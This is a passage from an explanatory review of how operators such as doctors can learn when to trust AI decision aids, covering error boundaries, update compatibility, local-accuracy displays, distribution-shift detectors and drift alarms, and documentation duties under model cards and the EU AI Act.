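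A clear boundary can be more useful than a small advantage in accuracy. Suppose a competing fracture AI is right on 91% of adults and 91% of children, making it more accurate overall than the 89% AI. A doctor who is 85% accurate can do no better than follow the competing AI every time and be right in 91% of cases. With the less accurate AI and its known boundary, the same doctor reaches 93%.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a study in which people directed an AI in a battle game. The researchers had made the AI stop attacking in certain situations, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the flaw knew when to switch the AI off and could also lure enemies out of that corner to prevent the failure. Such evidence is still scarce, and *Navigating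 AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared the effects of different patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that break what operators have learned

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team less accurate. Suppose the manufacturer of the fracture AI could release either of two new versions, both right on 91% of scans. The last column assumes the doctor still follows the AI only on adults.

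| Version | Adults | Children | AI alone | Doctor with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95% | 65% | 89% | 93% |
| Update A | 90% | 95% | 91% | 89% |
| Update B | 95% | 75% | 91% | 93% |

Update A lowers the team's accuracy by 4 points because the doctor now follows the AI where it has become worse and ignores it where it has become better. Telling the doctor about the change would only partly solve the problem, because even the best strategy with update A, which is to follow it on every scan, gives 91%. That is still less than the doctor achieved with the old version.

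Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how well an update fits users' experience:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

The old version was right on 890 scans. Update A is right on 40 fewer adult scans, so it can repeat at most 850 of those successes, and its compatibility is at most 96%. Update B's compatibility can reach 100% if it is wrong only on scans the old version also got wrong.

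The researchers found that standard training methods didn't produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose adding a penalty during training for each mistake on a case that the old version got right. Developers can then choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility.

### Finding boundaries and putting them into words

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, explain why developers often can't repair a model's known failures. Developers can't edit a neural network the way they edit ordinary software, and retraining it to remove one failure can cause others and may require expensive new data. The paper proposes giving users "behavior descriptions", short statements about how the AI performs on a particular kind of case, and revising them with each model update. These should be simple, help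 the user decide what to do, and cover only common or serious failures.

In a test of the idea, 225 online workers sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, or identified satellite images or birds. Each worker saw 30 cases. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of 10 cases from two groups it handled badly. In the review task, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Some workers had no AI, some had the AI, and others had the AI with a warning on each of the 10 cases from the weak groups, for example that the model is 20% accurate on this type of review.

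In the review and bird tasks, workers who had the AI with warnings were significantly more accurate than workers with no AI, while those who had the AI without warnings were not. However, the two groups with the AI did not differ significantly from each other in any task. Each group had only about 25 people. On the satellite images, workers were right about 90% of the time on their own, so an AI with 73% accuracy could do little to help them.

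The warnings helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker. People could tell them apart without the AI, did worse when they saw its wrong labels, and recovered when they also saw the warnings.

The warnings didn't significantly help workers on the groups of reviews where the AI was weak. The AI was wrong on 7 of those 10 reviews, and there were only two possible answers, so workers could have got 7 right by always choosing the opposite of its answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that workers didn't know what to do once they knew the AI was probably wrong. It might help more to warn workers that the other answer is usually correct.

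Much of the improvement over having no AI came from the 20 ordinary cases. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that marking the weak groups made the AI seem more dependable elsewhere. Users can reasonably infer this, because the AI is more accurate than average on cases without a warning. In the fracture example, the AI is right on 89% of all scans but 95% of those outside the known weak group.

Cabrera and colleagues picked their weak groups from earlier research on similar tasks. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search. Their method has four steps:

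1. Record how people answer without the AI, and when they choose to use its answer.
2. Convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together.
3. Search for a region where a change in people's habits would prevent the most errors. The region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same choice, using or ignoring the AI, should be best for most cases in it.
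4. Ask a language model to describe the region. Then find cases outside it that fit the description and cases inside it that don't, and ask for a better description.

In one example, the region contained night-time pictures of empty highways. The first description didn't mention that the roads were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when they were present. After the language model was given a picture of a busy street at night, it added that the roads were empty.

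The third step accounts for people's current behaviour. If doctors follow the fracture AI on all 200 children, they get 130 right; deciding alone, they would get 170 right. Teaching them that the AI is unreliable on children would prevent 40 errors. If they already ignore the AI on children, teaching them this would prevent none, even though the AI is just as bad at those scans.

The researchers turned each region into a short lesson. Participants tried an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the general rule. About 50 people in each group looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, and others answered exam questions with GPT-3.5's help. Some participants saw the rule on screen whenever it applied, whether or not they had taken the lessons.

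| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and rules on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only significant improvement over the AI's help alone. They had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 was far better than the participants on these questions, and that its explanations often already signaled uncertainty. A large gap in accuracy also leaves fewer regions where a person does better than the AI.

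Every participant, with or without lessons, also read a card listing the AI's accuracy in different circumstances. It was 86% for images without traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four, and 90% for those with more than five. But the task was to decide whether an image contained a traffic light, so participants couldn't know which figure applied until they had the answer. A hit rate has the same drawback for a doctor, because it applies only to patients who have the disease. A boundary condition is usable only if the operator can check it beforehand, as with a patient's age or the absence of cars, which was also on the card.

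### Listing where to trust the AI

An organisation can also list the types of cases on which it trusts an AI and treat everything else with caution. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, using a model that detects abusive comments. People choose the trusted types before the AI goes into use, and the AI then acts only on those, so nobody has to review each decision. This suits jobs with huge numbers of minor decisions, such as moderating an online forum.

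In the experiment, 240 online workers searched for words in a collection of comments, and most could also see how the model had classified the comments containing those words. Each worker chose at least 10 words. The system then reported a comment only if it contained a chosen word and the model classified it as abusive. For comparison, some workers wrote rules without the model, which reported every comment containing a chosen word.

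The researchers measured what share of the reported comments really were abusive (the positive predictive value). On Wikipedia comments, the kind the model was trained on, the workers' trusted regions gave a higher share than either the model alone or the simple rules. On Reddit comments, which were new to the model, they still improved on the model alone but not on the simple rules. The model was much weaker on Reddit, where just 58% of its reports were correct even when it reported only the comments it scored highest.

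Trusted regions can use words that would be useless in a simple rule. A rule that reported every comment containing "you" would flag many harmless comments, but on Wikipedia the model could usually distinguish an insult from an ordinary "you". Workers who saw a list of the words the model relied on most chose their own words faster. But on Reddit their reports were less accurate than reports from the simple rules, probably because the list included a common swear word that Reddit users also put in friendly comments.

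In these results, the researchers didn't count abusive comments outside the trusted regions as errors, even though the system takes no action on them. A forum can accept some missed insults, but a hospital using this approach would need a doctor to read every scan outside the AI's trusted region.

### Local accuracy compared with confidence

An operator doesn't have to remember a boundary if the display shows the AI's local accuracy for each case. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this with showing the model's confidence. The task was to predict from details such as age, education and working hours whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right on 80% of new cases.

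To find where the AI failed, the researchers trained a separate decision tree on the same people. This tree predicted whether the AI had classified each person correctly, instead of whether the person earned more than $80,000. A decision tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions about their features, so the people in each final group are similar. The AI's local accuracy is the share of a group that it classified correctly.

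This tree had 517 nodes and up to 10 levels of questions, too many to memorise, so the researchers displayed only the result, for example "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". This percentage came from a record of right and wrong answers, whereas similar wording in the income study by Zhang and colleagues described the model's own probability.

The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the AI was right, compared with the 50% that guessing would give on an equal mix of right and wrong answers. The tree also learned from mistakes the AI made on its own training data, where the AI was right 90% of the time instead of 80%. Mozannar and colleagues avoid this by using cases the AI has never seen.

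The study had 272 participants in five groups. Each participant made 10 practice predictions and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether it was correct. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

| Information shown | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No AI | .780 |
| AI's advice only | .790 |
| Advice, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | .796 |
| Advice and the AI's confidence | .825 |
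| Advice, overall accuracy and local accuracy | .815 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, and their scores didn't differ reliably from each other. People who saw local accuracy scored 2.5 points higher than people who saw advice alone, or one more correct answer out of 40. The published analysis doesn't include a test of whether this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately, so differences between the two sets of participants may have affected comparisons with that group.

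The effect on reliance was larger than the average scores suggest. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that four came with a low signal, below 80%, and four with a misleadingly high one. The next table shows how the odds of following the AI changed compared with seeing its advice alone, after adjusting for age and practice score. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Information added | AI right | AI wrong, low signal | AI wrong, high signal |
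|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Local accuracy | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Participants used both signals sensibly, following the AI more when the number was high and less when it was low. But this also made them more likely to accept wrong advice when the number was high. Misleading local accuracy did somewhat less harm than misleading confidence, though the difference wasn't significant.

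The experiment can't show whether local accuracy is a better signal than confidence. It used only cases on which the two agreed, so that if one was above 80%, the other was too. Participants in the two groups therefore got nearly the same information under different labels. An outside record could help mainly because it might give a low figure when the model is confidently wrong, and the selection excluded such cases. The selection also fixed the share of errors with misleading signals at half, when in practice that share would depend on how good the tree is.

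### Failures that nobody has found

Even where the law requires a supplier to state an AI's limits, the supplier can list only failures that someone has found. A list that looks complete could also make operators less careful about cases it doesn't cover. The studies by Cabrera and by Behzad suggest this risk is real, because people tended to rely more on an AI when they saw a high local accuracy or no warning.

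Suppose that 50 of the 800 adults in the fracture test are wearing a plaster cast, and that nobody has noticed that the AI is right on only 20 of them. A cautious doctor who has no list of the AI's known failures happens to distrust it on casts but follows it on everyone else, including children, and is right on about 91% of scans. The doctor then learns about the problem with children, assumes that the AI is reliable on adults, and starts following it on casts too. Per 1,000 scans, the doctor loses about 22 correct answers on casts but gains 40 on children, so accuracy still rises to 93%. An incomplete list does harm only if it causes more mistakes than it prevents. If the doctor knew about both problems, accuracy would be about 95%.

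The supplier could reduce the false reassurance by stating how many of the known errors involve the listed limits. Of the fracture AI's 110 errors, 70 involved children and the other 40 have no known pattern. Stating this would give doctors a reason to stay alert with adults and the supplier a reason to keep looking for patterns in the other 40.

Automated searches can add to a list of an AI's known failures but can't show that the list is complete. Mozannar and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they had planted regions where the AI or the person did badly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the regions the method found matched the planted ones with a score of 0.02 on road images, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. The regions the method found in real road images were still good enough to improve people's decisions.

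Cabrera and colleagues suggest collecting failure reports from users, who see far more cases than the testers did. This works best for mistakes that users can recognise. A doctor will notice an alert on an obviously healthy bone, but may never learn about a fracture that both the doctor and the AI missed.

A list of trusted regions protects against some undiscovered failures, because the operator is cautious about everything untested. It doesn't help with the casts if the hospital trusts the AI on all adults. If all 1,000 test scans had come from adults, no analysis of past errors could have revealed the problem with children, and the doctor would need a warning that a child's scan is unlike anything in the test.

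## Distribution-shift flags: warning that the data have changed

A shift flag can warn the doctor about an unfamiliar kind of scan even when nobody has measured the AI's accuracy on it. The flag signals a distribution shift, which is any difference between the data on which developers trained or tested an AI and the data it now receives. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) points out that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently on unexpected inputs, although one might hope for a warning.

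### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a scan and y the true answer, fracture or no fracture. How often each combination of the two occurs can change in several ways, because

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

P(x) is how common each kind of scan is, and P(y|x) is the chance that a scan of that kind shows a fracture. P(y) is the base rate of fractures, and P(x|y) describes what broken and healthy bones look like on scans.

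| What changes | Usual name | Example | Can the scans alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | Covariate shift | More of the patients are children | Yes, with enough scans |
| How common each outcome is, P(y) | Label shift | 3% of scans show a fracture instead of 30% | Often, but it can look like another change |
| The relation between them, P(y\|x) | Concept shift | Doctors start counting hairline cracks as fractures | Not if the scans stay the same |

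Suppose the fracture AI moves to a hospital where half the patients are children. It is still right on 95% of adults and 65% of children, so its overall accuracy falls from 89% to 80%. The doctor is right on 85% of scans. A doctor who knows only the overall figures should switch from following the AI to ignoring it, but the display may still show 89%. A doctor who knows that the AI is less accurate on children can reach 90% by following it only on adults.

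In this example, performance drops because the AI meets more hard scans, not because it has become worse at reading any kind of scan. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method that splits a drop in performance by cause, including an increase in hard cases that were common in training and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The increase in hard cases would account for all nine points here.

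A change in the relation between scans and diagnoses can lower the AI's accuracy even when every scan looks the same as before. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 test scans show hairline cracks that the AI doesn't flag, and doctors used to record these scans as healthy. If doctors start counting the cracks as fractures, 40 correct rejections become misses, and the AI's accuracy falls from 89% to 85%.

Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. Replacing a scanner changes the images and may also remove a link between scanner and diagnosis that the model had been using.

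### Case flags and drift alarms

A case flag marks one unusual input. A drift alarm compares a batch of recent inputs with older ones and reports when the population has changed. According to Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, a case flag helps someone decide whether to use a particular prediction, while a drift alarm helps them decide whether to withdraw the model and retrain it.

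A hospital needs both kinds of flag. Children made up a fifth of the fracture AI's test, so no individual child is unusual, and a case flag might not go off even while accuracy fell by nine points. A single patient with a rare bone disorder should trigger a case flag but won't noticeably change a batch of 200 scans.

Drift alarms are useful mainly because they can warn people before the true outcomes are known. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American e-commerce company that used a model to predict which customers would leave. The model did much worse on customers who had joined after a marketing campaign, but the company discovered this only a few months later, when it could see who had left. The campaign had changed the mix of customers, so comparing new inputs with earlier ones might have warned the company sooner.

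### How a case flag works

For data in a table, a detector can check whether each value lies within the range in the training data. If a loan model learned from applicants aged 21 to 70, the detector flags an applicant aged 19. A range check misses strange combinations of ordinary values, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. It is also of little use for images, because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself.

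A common detector for images uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the familiar cases, relative to their usual spread. For the fracture AI, developers could build it as follows:

1. Run the training scans through the AI and save each one's embedding (its list of numbers).
2. Calculate the average embedding, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
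3. For a new scan with embedding z, calculate the distance D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).
4. Calculate the same distance for familiar scans that the developers kept out of training, and set the threshold at the value that 90% of them fall below.
5. Flag any new scan whose distance is above the threshold.

If an embedding had only two numbers, and they varied independently, D would be √(a² + b²), where a and b are the numbers' distances from their averages, in standard deviations. If the numbers also followed bell curves, 90% of familiar scans would have a distance below 2.15. A scan with a = 1 and b = 3 would have a distance of √10, or about 3.16, so the detector would flag it. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Some versions of the method also calculate a separate centre for each category and measure the distance to the nearest one.

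Step 4 sets the rate of false flags, here 10% of familiar scans, without using any unfamiliar ones. It doesn't determine how many unfamiliar scans the detector will catch. Developers can estimate that by leaving a known group, such as children, out of training and counting how many of their scans the detector flags. But a detector that catches 80% of children's scans may catch a much smaller share of scans of patients in plaster casts, and developers can't run this test for kinds of cases they haven't thought of.

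A model's own confidence scores can't replace a separate detector, because they become less dependable as the data shift. An ordinary classifier has to divide its probabilities among the categories it knows. Given an X-ray of a dog's leg, the fracture AI would still answer "fracture" or "no fracture", perhaps with high confidence. Developers have tried to correct this with models that give low confidence to unfamiliar inputs, but Ginsberg and colleagues cite a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in which every method got worse as the shift increased.

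### How a drift alarm works

One well-known drift alarm compares the AI's recent scores with its scores on old cases. It needs no true answers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two sets of numbers, finds the score at which the two sets differ most in the share of cases at or below it. The alarm sounds if

largest gap > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm)),

where n is the number of old cases, m the number of recent ones and α the chance of a false alarm that the hospital will accept in each test.

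In the fracture AI's test, 40% of the 1,000 scans had a confidence score below 90%. Suppose that share was 30% for adults and 80% for children. At the hospital where half the patients are children, about 55% of scans should then score below 90%. If 55% of the first 200 scans do, and the two sets of scores differ most at the 90% mark, the gap is 15 percentage points. This exceeds the threshold of 10.5 points for α = 5%, so the alarm sounds. After only 50 scans, the threshold would have been 19.7 points, and the same gap would not have set off the alarm.

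A hospital that runs this test every week with α at 5% should expect two or three false alarms a year. Setting α at 0.1% reduces that to about one every 20 years, but it also raises the threshold for 200 scans to 15.1 points, so the test narrowly misses the change. With 400 scans the threshold is 11.5 points, which is low enough to detect it. A hospital that takes 200 scans a week would therefore get the warning a week or so later under the stricter setting, which may be worth it for so few false alarms.

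Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tested this kind of alarm on images they had altered, for example by rotating or cropping. According to Ginsberg and colleagues, it could detect several such changes from about 200 images. But it uses only the AI's scores, so it can miss even a large change in the population if the spread of scores stays the same. If children's scans received the same spread of scores as adults', the alarm would not go off, however many children were scanned.

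A hospital also needs to know what has changed. It can find out by training a separate classifier to tell recent cases from old ones, then looking at the cases the classifier most confidently identifies as recent. If most of those scans are of children, staff can look up the AI's record on children. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton found that methods of this type tend to help describe a shift and judge whether it is harmful.

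The score test can also sound when nothing is wrong. If the new hospital mostly treated adults with obvious breaks, the AI's scores would rise, and so would its accuracy. Some changes make no difference at all, because developers train many image models on shifted and rotated copies of each picture so that position doesn't matter. Ginsberg and colleagues designed an alarm, the Detectron, that is meant to respond only to harmful changes in the inputs. It works like this:

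1. Take a batch of recent scans without diagnoses, and a batch of old scans that the AI has never seen.
2. Train a new model of the same type as the AI. It must agree with the AI on the original training data, but disagree with it on as many of the recent scans as possible.
3. Train further models to disagree on the recent scans where the earlier ones couldn't, and count the share of scans on which at least one model disagrees.
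4. Do the same with the batch of old scans, to get a baseline.
5. Sound the alarm if the models disagree on more of the recent scans than of the old ones, by a margin too large to be chance.

The training data should determine the answer for familiar scans, so a new model shouldn't be able to give different answers from the AI's on them without also making mistakes on the training data. If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the recent scans, the training data didn't determine the answers for those scans, and the AI's answers are partly arbitrary.

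To keep a model from giving up accuracy on old scans in order to disagree on new ones, the method counts each disagreement only 1/(m + 1) as much as one agreement on the training data, where m is the number of recent scans. With 20 recent scans, disagreeing on all of them counts 20/21 as much as agreeing on a single training scan. In tests on images and tables, the Detectron did better than earlier methods, particularly with small batches, some of only ten cases. Its drawback is that each check requires training a set of models.

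Ginsberg and colleagues state that without true answers, a method can detect only a change in the inputs. The Detectron, like the simpler alarm, would therefore miss the new definition of a fracture.

### Why unfamiliar doesn't mean wrong

A case flag indicates that an input is unusual. The doctor wants to know whether the answer is wrong, and the two can be far apart. Suppose 5% of scans are novel, meaning of a kind absent from the training data. The detector flags 80% of the novel scans and, by mistake, 10% of the familiar ones. The AI is right on 60% of novel scans and 90% of familiar ones, whether or not the detector flags them. Out of 10,000 scans:

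| Scans | Number | AI right | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and novel | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Flagged but familiar | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| All flagged | 1,350 | 1,095 | 81% |
| Not flagged | 8,650 | 7,755 | 90% |

Only 30% of the flagged scans are novel because novel scans are rare, just as most fracture alerts are false when fractures are rare. The AI is right on 81% of the flagged scans, so a doctor who took the flag to mean "the AI is probably wrong" would be mistaken.

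The flag can still change what the doctor should do. If the doctor is right on 85% of both flagged and unflagged scans, and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, then when the two disagree, the AI is right 60% of the time on unflagged scans and 43% of the time on flagged ones. The doctor should therefore accept the AI's reading in a disagreement over an unflagged scan, but keep their own if the scan is flagged.

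The benefit is small, however. A doctor who follows the AI on unflagged scans and decides alone on flagged ones gains 25 percentage points of accuracy on the novel scans that the detector catches, but loses 5 on the familiar scans that it flags by mistake. Over 10,000 scans, the doctor gains 100 correct answers and loses 47.5, a net gain of about 52 that raises accuracy from 88.5% to 89%. A doctor who is right on only 80% of scans would do slightly worse by deciding alone on flagged scans than by following the AI.

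A stricter threshold can be better even though it misses more novel scans. If the detector caught only 60% of novel scans but wrongly flagged just 2% of familiar ones, it would raise 490 flags instead of 1,350, and the doctor would gain about 65 correct answers instead of 52. The best threshold depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI are on each kind of scan, so fixing the false-flag rate in advance, as is usually done, may not produce it.

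As with boundary conditions, the gain from the flag disappears if the unfamiliar scans are as hard for the doctor as for the AI. The flag is then more useful as a reason to call a specialist.

### How people treat unfamiliar cases without a flag

The evidence is mixed on whether operators notice for themselves when an AI is unreliable on the data it is given. If they did, they would hardly need a flag. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that under covariate shift people relied on a model more on unfamiliar data, where it was less accurate. This may be because data unfamiliar to a model can also be unfamiliar to people, leaving them with little else to rely on.

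Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found a different pattern in two of their three tasks. They criticized earlier experiments for testing the AI under its best conditions, which left people little to contribute. Researchers normally split one dataset at random, train the AI on one part and show people cases from the other, so every case resembles the training data. Liu and colleagues deliberately included unfamiliar cases. For example, when predicting whether a defendant would offend again, they could train an AI only on older defendants and then test it on both older and younger defendants.

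The study used two datasets on defendants and one of short biographies, from which participants had to work out a person's profession. On the defendants, people agreed with the AI less often when a case was unfamiliar to it, and they followed fewer of its wrong predictions on such cases. On the biographies, the pattern was reversed, and people agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases, as in the study by Chiang and Yin.

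On familiar cases, people with the AI's help tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar defendants, they occasionally did slightly better than the AI. The narrower gap does not by itself show human skill, because the gap can also narrow when the AI gets worse.

Liu and colleagues also let some participants edit the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. In principle, this could show when a model is extrapolating badly. Participants often found the tool useful, but it didn't improve their decisions. In the defendant tasks, those who had it were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

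### Warnings and endorsements

*Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested how operators respond when they do get a flag. In the online experiments, participants received an algorithm's prediction and could adjust it. Some cases resembled the training data ("inliers"). In others ("outliers"), the algorithm had to extrapolate and could make larger errors, so participants should have adjusted those predictions more.

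The researchers expected people to adjust different estimates by amounts that were too similar. Suppose an algorithm's price estimates are $2,000 too low for ordinary houses and $20,000 too low for very large ones. Someone who adds $11,000 to every estimate will be $9,000 too high on ordinary houses and $9,000 too low on very large ones, even though $11,000 is the right average adjustment for an equal mix of the two.

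The first experiment confirmed this. Participants who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers deviated from the best possible prediction by 143% to 176% more, on average, than participants who saw only one kind. People could evidently learn a suitable adjustment for one kind of case but had trouble switching between two.

In the second experiment, participants saw a warning when the values in a case were outliers and an endorsement when they were inliers.

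| Information shown | Reduction in deviation from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Warning on outliers | 35% |
| Endorsement on inliers | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

Even both together probably wouldn't remove the whole problem. If the deviations in the first experiment fell by 49%, participants with a mixture of cases would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than those with only one kind.

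Adding endorsements helped even though the absence of a warning already implied that a case was ordinary. With a label on every case, operators don't have to notice that a warning is missing and work out what that means.

The third experiment added "fringeliers", the researchers' term for cases with values just outside the range of the training data. A detector either gives a warning or doesn't, however far a case lies outside that range. If an algorithm learned from houses of up to 300 square metres, a house of 305 gets the same warning as a house of 900, though the algorithm's estimate for the smaller house is probably fine. An operator who treats all warnings alike could then over-correct. The researchers found that warnings and endorsements still helped when these cases were included.

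These results are encouraging, but the experiments measured how far participants deviated from the best prediction they could have made with the available information, which is a more lenient test than accuracy. Participants also made numerical predictions, so they could adjust the algorithm's answer slightly, whereas a doctor who receives a fracture alert has to accept or reject it.

INFORMS's *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI* describes a closely related habit, in which people rely on an AI equally whether or not they have relevant information it lacks. A doctor with this habit would give the AI's advice the same weight before and after pressing on the painful spot. A shift flag can't alert operators to information that they have and the AI lacks, because it only signals that the AI is less informed than usual.

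Harris, Capiola and colleagues found a less welcome effect in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025). They gave 130 online participants grids of 15 animal pictures that a model had labelled "cat" or "dog", and 18 seconds per grid to correct its mistakes. Each grid contained five mistakes, all marked with a yellow border to show low confidence. Half the participants saw mistakes on cats and dogs, and the other half saw mistakes on squirrels and other small mammals. Both groups had read that the model couldn't classify those small mammals.

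Participants who saw the model fail on squirrels felt they understood better how it worked, and they made corrections faster. But they corrected fewer of its mistakes, when the researchers had predicted they would correct more. Every group saw the borders, so the experiment can't show whether the flags themselves helped.

Time pressure probably played a part. Participants began with a bonus of $5 and lost 25 cents for each picture left with the wrong label. Their average bonus was $3.30, so about seven of their 75 labels were wrong, even though a yellow border marked each of the model's 25 mistakes.

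### The lack of tests with professionals

Few experiments, if any, seem to have given shift flags to practising doctors and measured their decisions. Medical research has studied how changes in data affect models separately from how doctors respond to advice, and *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) discusses one study of each. Zech and colleagues (2018) showed that the accuracy of pneumonia-detection models varied between hospitals, but they didn't study how clinicians relied on the models. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians accurate and inaccurate advice about chest X-rays and found that physicians at all levels of expertise were susceptible to the inaccurate advice. They didn't test a warning that the X-rays were unfamiliar to the source of the advice.

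The nearest recent evidence concerns a different signal, the supporting citation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave 46 physicians advice from a language model, sometimes with a citation. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with the advice. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, a citation raised the share who adopted the advice from 34% to 77%, but when the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the share who resisted it fell from 92% to 35%.

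An endorsement such as "this case resembles the training data" might well have the same double effect, since it too makes advice seem better supported without showing that it is correct. In the example with 10,000 scans, the AI is wrong on 895 of the scans that the detector doesn't flag, and 855 of these are familiar. On those 855, the endorsement would be true but could still encourage the doctor to accept a wrong answer. We don't know whether doctors would react this way. They may also be better than online participants at judging which unusual features matter, so the 49% reduction may not carry over to hospitals.

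### False alarms and silent detectors

Operators who learn that 70% of flags fall on familiar cases may start to ignore them, as Parasuraman and Riley found with older kinds of alarm. In the example, a doctor who ignored the flags would lose only half a point of accuracy. The larger danger is that the doctor also dismisses a rare flag that matters, such as one on a scan from a faulty machine. Showing the distance from the training data, or the feature that triggered the flag, would let the doctor tell that scan from a borderline one.

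The people who choose a detector may misjudge it too. In a laboratory experiment, Ugarov and colleagues (*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, 2026) told participants how likely a bad event was and how often a warning would be false or fail to appear, then asked how much they would pay for the warning. The amounts were only weakly related to what the warning was worth. A hospital could reduce this risk by using its own figures to calculate the gain, as in the example, before it buys a detector or sets a threshold.

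The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret than a false alarm. The AI may be working well, the detector may have missed a novel case, as it does with 20% of them in the example, or the case may be familiar but hard, like a child's scan. With a drift alarm, there may be too few recent cases to detect a change, or the relation between scans and diagnoses may have changed while the scans stayed the same. A display can therefore accurately read "no shift detected", but no detector of this kind can establish that the AI is "operating normally".

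Staff can notice some changes that a detector misses, because they often know the cause before any data arrive. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* recommends that hospitals check regularly for changes such as new scanners or computer systems, and give frontline staff a way to report a suspected shift for formal review. For example, a radiologist who hears that the hospital now counts hairline cracks as fractures can report the change the same day.

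After an alarm sounds, the hospital still needs confirmed diagnoses to learn how much the AI's accuracy has changed. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, it may take a few hundred diagnoses to show that the AI is now worse than the doctor, and collecting them may take weeks. In the meantime, a notice that the share of children has risen from 20% to 50% is far more useful than the message "data drift detected", because doctors who already know the AI's record on children can immediately stop following its advice for those patients.

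## What documentation rules require operators to be told

If an AI performs worse on children, most doctors can learn this only from its supplier, usually through a document. Governments have begun to regulate what these documents contain.

### Model cards

Many of today's rules resemble the proposal in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with every trained model. The card covers the model's intended use, the factors that may affect its performance, the training and test data, the test results, and any caveats.

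Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of those groups, such as older men. One of their examples is a model that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. This error rate is 100% minus the positive predictive value, so it applies directly to an answer the operator has just received.

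Model cards are voluntary, and developers tend to leave out the parts an operator most needs. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

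### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of this information for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed purposes, such as assessing loan applicants, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act places duties on the provider (the supplier) and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). For the fracture AI, the deployer is the hospital, not the doctor who reads the scan.

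Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the provider must supply instructions for use that are clear and comprehensible to deployers. Their contents include:

- the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, with the metrics
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect this accuracy
- "when appropriate", performance on specific groups of people
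- "when appropriate", specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data
- "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output
- changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned in advance

The second item is close to a boundary condition. If the fracture AI's provider knows about the problem with children, it could try to argue that a separate figure for children isn't "appropriate". But a patient's age is arguably also a circumstance that affects accuracy, and the duty to disclose such circumstances isn't limited to cases where disclosure is "appropriate".

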